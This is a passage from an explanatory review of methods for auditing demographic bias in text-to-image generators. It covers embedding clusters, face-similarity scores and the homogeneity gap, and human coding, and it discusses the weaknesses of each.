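Luccioni and colleagues tried to compare generators without assigning a gender or ethnicity to anyone. They had three generators produce 2,040 pictures from 68 prompts that combined words for gender, including "non-binary person", with words for ethnicity. A model that answers questions about images turned each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the person's appearance. They then sorted the embeddings into 24 clusters of similar pictures. To audit a generator, they assigned its pictures of people in 146 occupations to these clusters and checked which clusters appeared too often or too rarely. They report that all three generators under-represented marginalised identities, to different extents.

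Clusters can capture combinations that a fixed list of labels would miss, such as older women with dark skin. But someone still has to interpret each cluster, and the obvious way is to look at which gender and ethnicity words produced its pictures. This last step therefore still relies on the labels, though more loosely. Someone also has to choose the number of clusters, and a different number could split or merge groups.

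The reference pictures are a more serious problem because they come from the generators under test. If a generator drew every "Native American" in a feathered headdress, the corresponding cluster would consist of people in headdresses, and a Native American accountant in a suit would be assigned to a different cluster. The audit would report that Native Americans were missing from the pictures of accountants, when it had shown only that headdresses were missing from them.

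Other clustering methods search for kinds of bias that nobody specified in advance. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) presents one that found ten ways to group the pictures for each occupation. The method agreed with people about the direction of the bias 72.3 percent of the time, so it is better for suggesting what to check than for measuring a skew. The paper also suggests that commercial generators with safeguards against familiar biases may lack them for less-discussed ones. *SCALEX* (2025) clusters a generator's internal representations instead of its finished pictures, so an outside auditor can use it only if the developer has released the model.

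### How alike are the faces?

A generator can draw plenty of people from one group and make them all look much the same. The researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi noticed that SDXL's Middle Eastern men all had beards and brown skin. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of six racial groups and used a classifier to convert each face into an embedding. They then calculated the cosine similarity between faces of the same group:

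similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the embeddings of two faces, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White faces were the least alike. After the researchers retrained SDXL on varied photographs of real people, the average for Middle Eastern faces fell to 0.41.

They then tested whether this sameness affects viewers. Some participants saw six Middle Eastern men with beards, and others saw six with varying amounts of facial hair. Compared with people who saw no pictures, the first group gave higher estimates of the share of Middle Eastern men who have beards, and the second gave lower ones. A face count would be six Middle Eastern men for both sets, so it clearly misses something that can change beliefs. The size of the effect is again uncertain, because participants had described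 each man's facial hair before answering.

The similarity scores are harder to interpret because the embeddings came from a classifier trained to recognise race. That training encourages it to place faces of the same race close together, possibly more tightly for some groups than for others. Mucher and colleagues used embeddings from a face recognition system instead. For each group, they calculated a "homogeneity gap", which is the average similarity within the group minus the average similarity between faces from different groups. Black faces had the highest within-group similarity on all three generators, with a gap of 0.110 for Flux Schnell.

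Face recognition systems have a related flaw. Balestri cites a US government test in which false positives (two different people judged to be the same person) were orders of magnitude more common for some demographic groups than for others. A system with this problem could score Black faces as more alike even if the generator varied them as much as White ones. To check, a researcher could calculate the same gap for photographs of real people and see whether the gap for generated faces is larger. Comparing two generators on the same racial group would also cancel much of the error.

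The mix of prompts can also raise the score. Imagen's gap was 0.239 for people with the surname Nguyen and 0.237 for Kim. Most people drawn for these names presumably looked East or Southeast Asian, so they would resemble one another more than the rest of the images even if the generator varied them well. Imagen drew only 40 faces in the darkest band of skin tone, and their average similarity was 0.405, compared with 0.183 in the next band. If most of the 40 came from a few prompts, the figure may reflect those prompts more than dark skin.

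### Paying people to look

Human coders can judge poses, clothing and settings in addition to faces, and coding a sample by hand is practical. If three people each spend ten seconds on every picture, 1,000 pictures take about eight hours of work in total.

Manual reviews are especially useful for finding things that no one thought to measure. The list of features that GPT-4o produced for Choi and colleagues included body type, wheels and headlights. When the researchers looked through all 2,700 pictures themselves, they found that all 20 of Imagen's cars for elderly people were missing at least one door. They also found that GPT Image 1 had put national flags on laptop screens for Asian customers and the words "Black is Beautiful" on cups for Black customers.

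But anyone who searches thousands of pictures for patterns will find some that are accidental. Choi and colleagues also noticed that 5 of Imagen's 20 cars for Black people had both gull-wing doors open, which is much weaker evidence than 20 out of 20. An auditor should treat such a pattern as a hypothesis, generate new images, and have people who don't know which prompt produced each picture count how often it appears.

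Coders can agree closely and still share a bias. The three who checked poses for AlDahoul and colleagues had an agreement score of at least 0.86, where 1 is perfect, but this doesn't show that people elsewhere would call the same pose submissive. According to Jin and colleagues, lighting and facial features influence how people rate skin tone even when they have a printed colour scale. Hiring coders from several countries and reporting their answers separately would show how much the results depend on where the coders are from. This would cost more, but an auditor could limit the extra coders to judgements likely to vary, such as race and sexualised poses, and use a single panel to record whether someone is standing or sitting.
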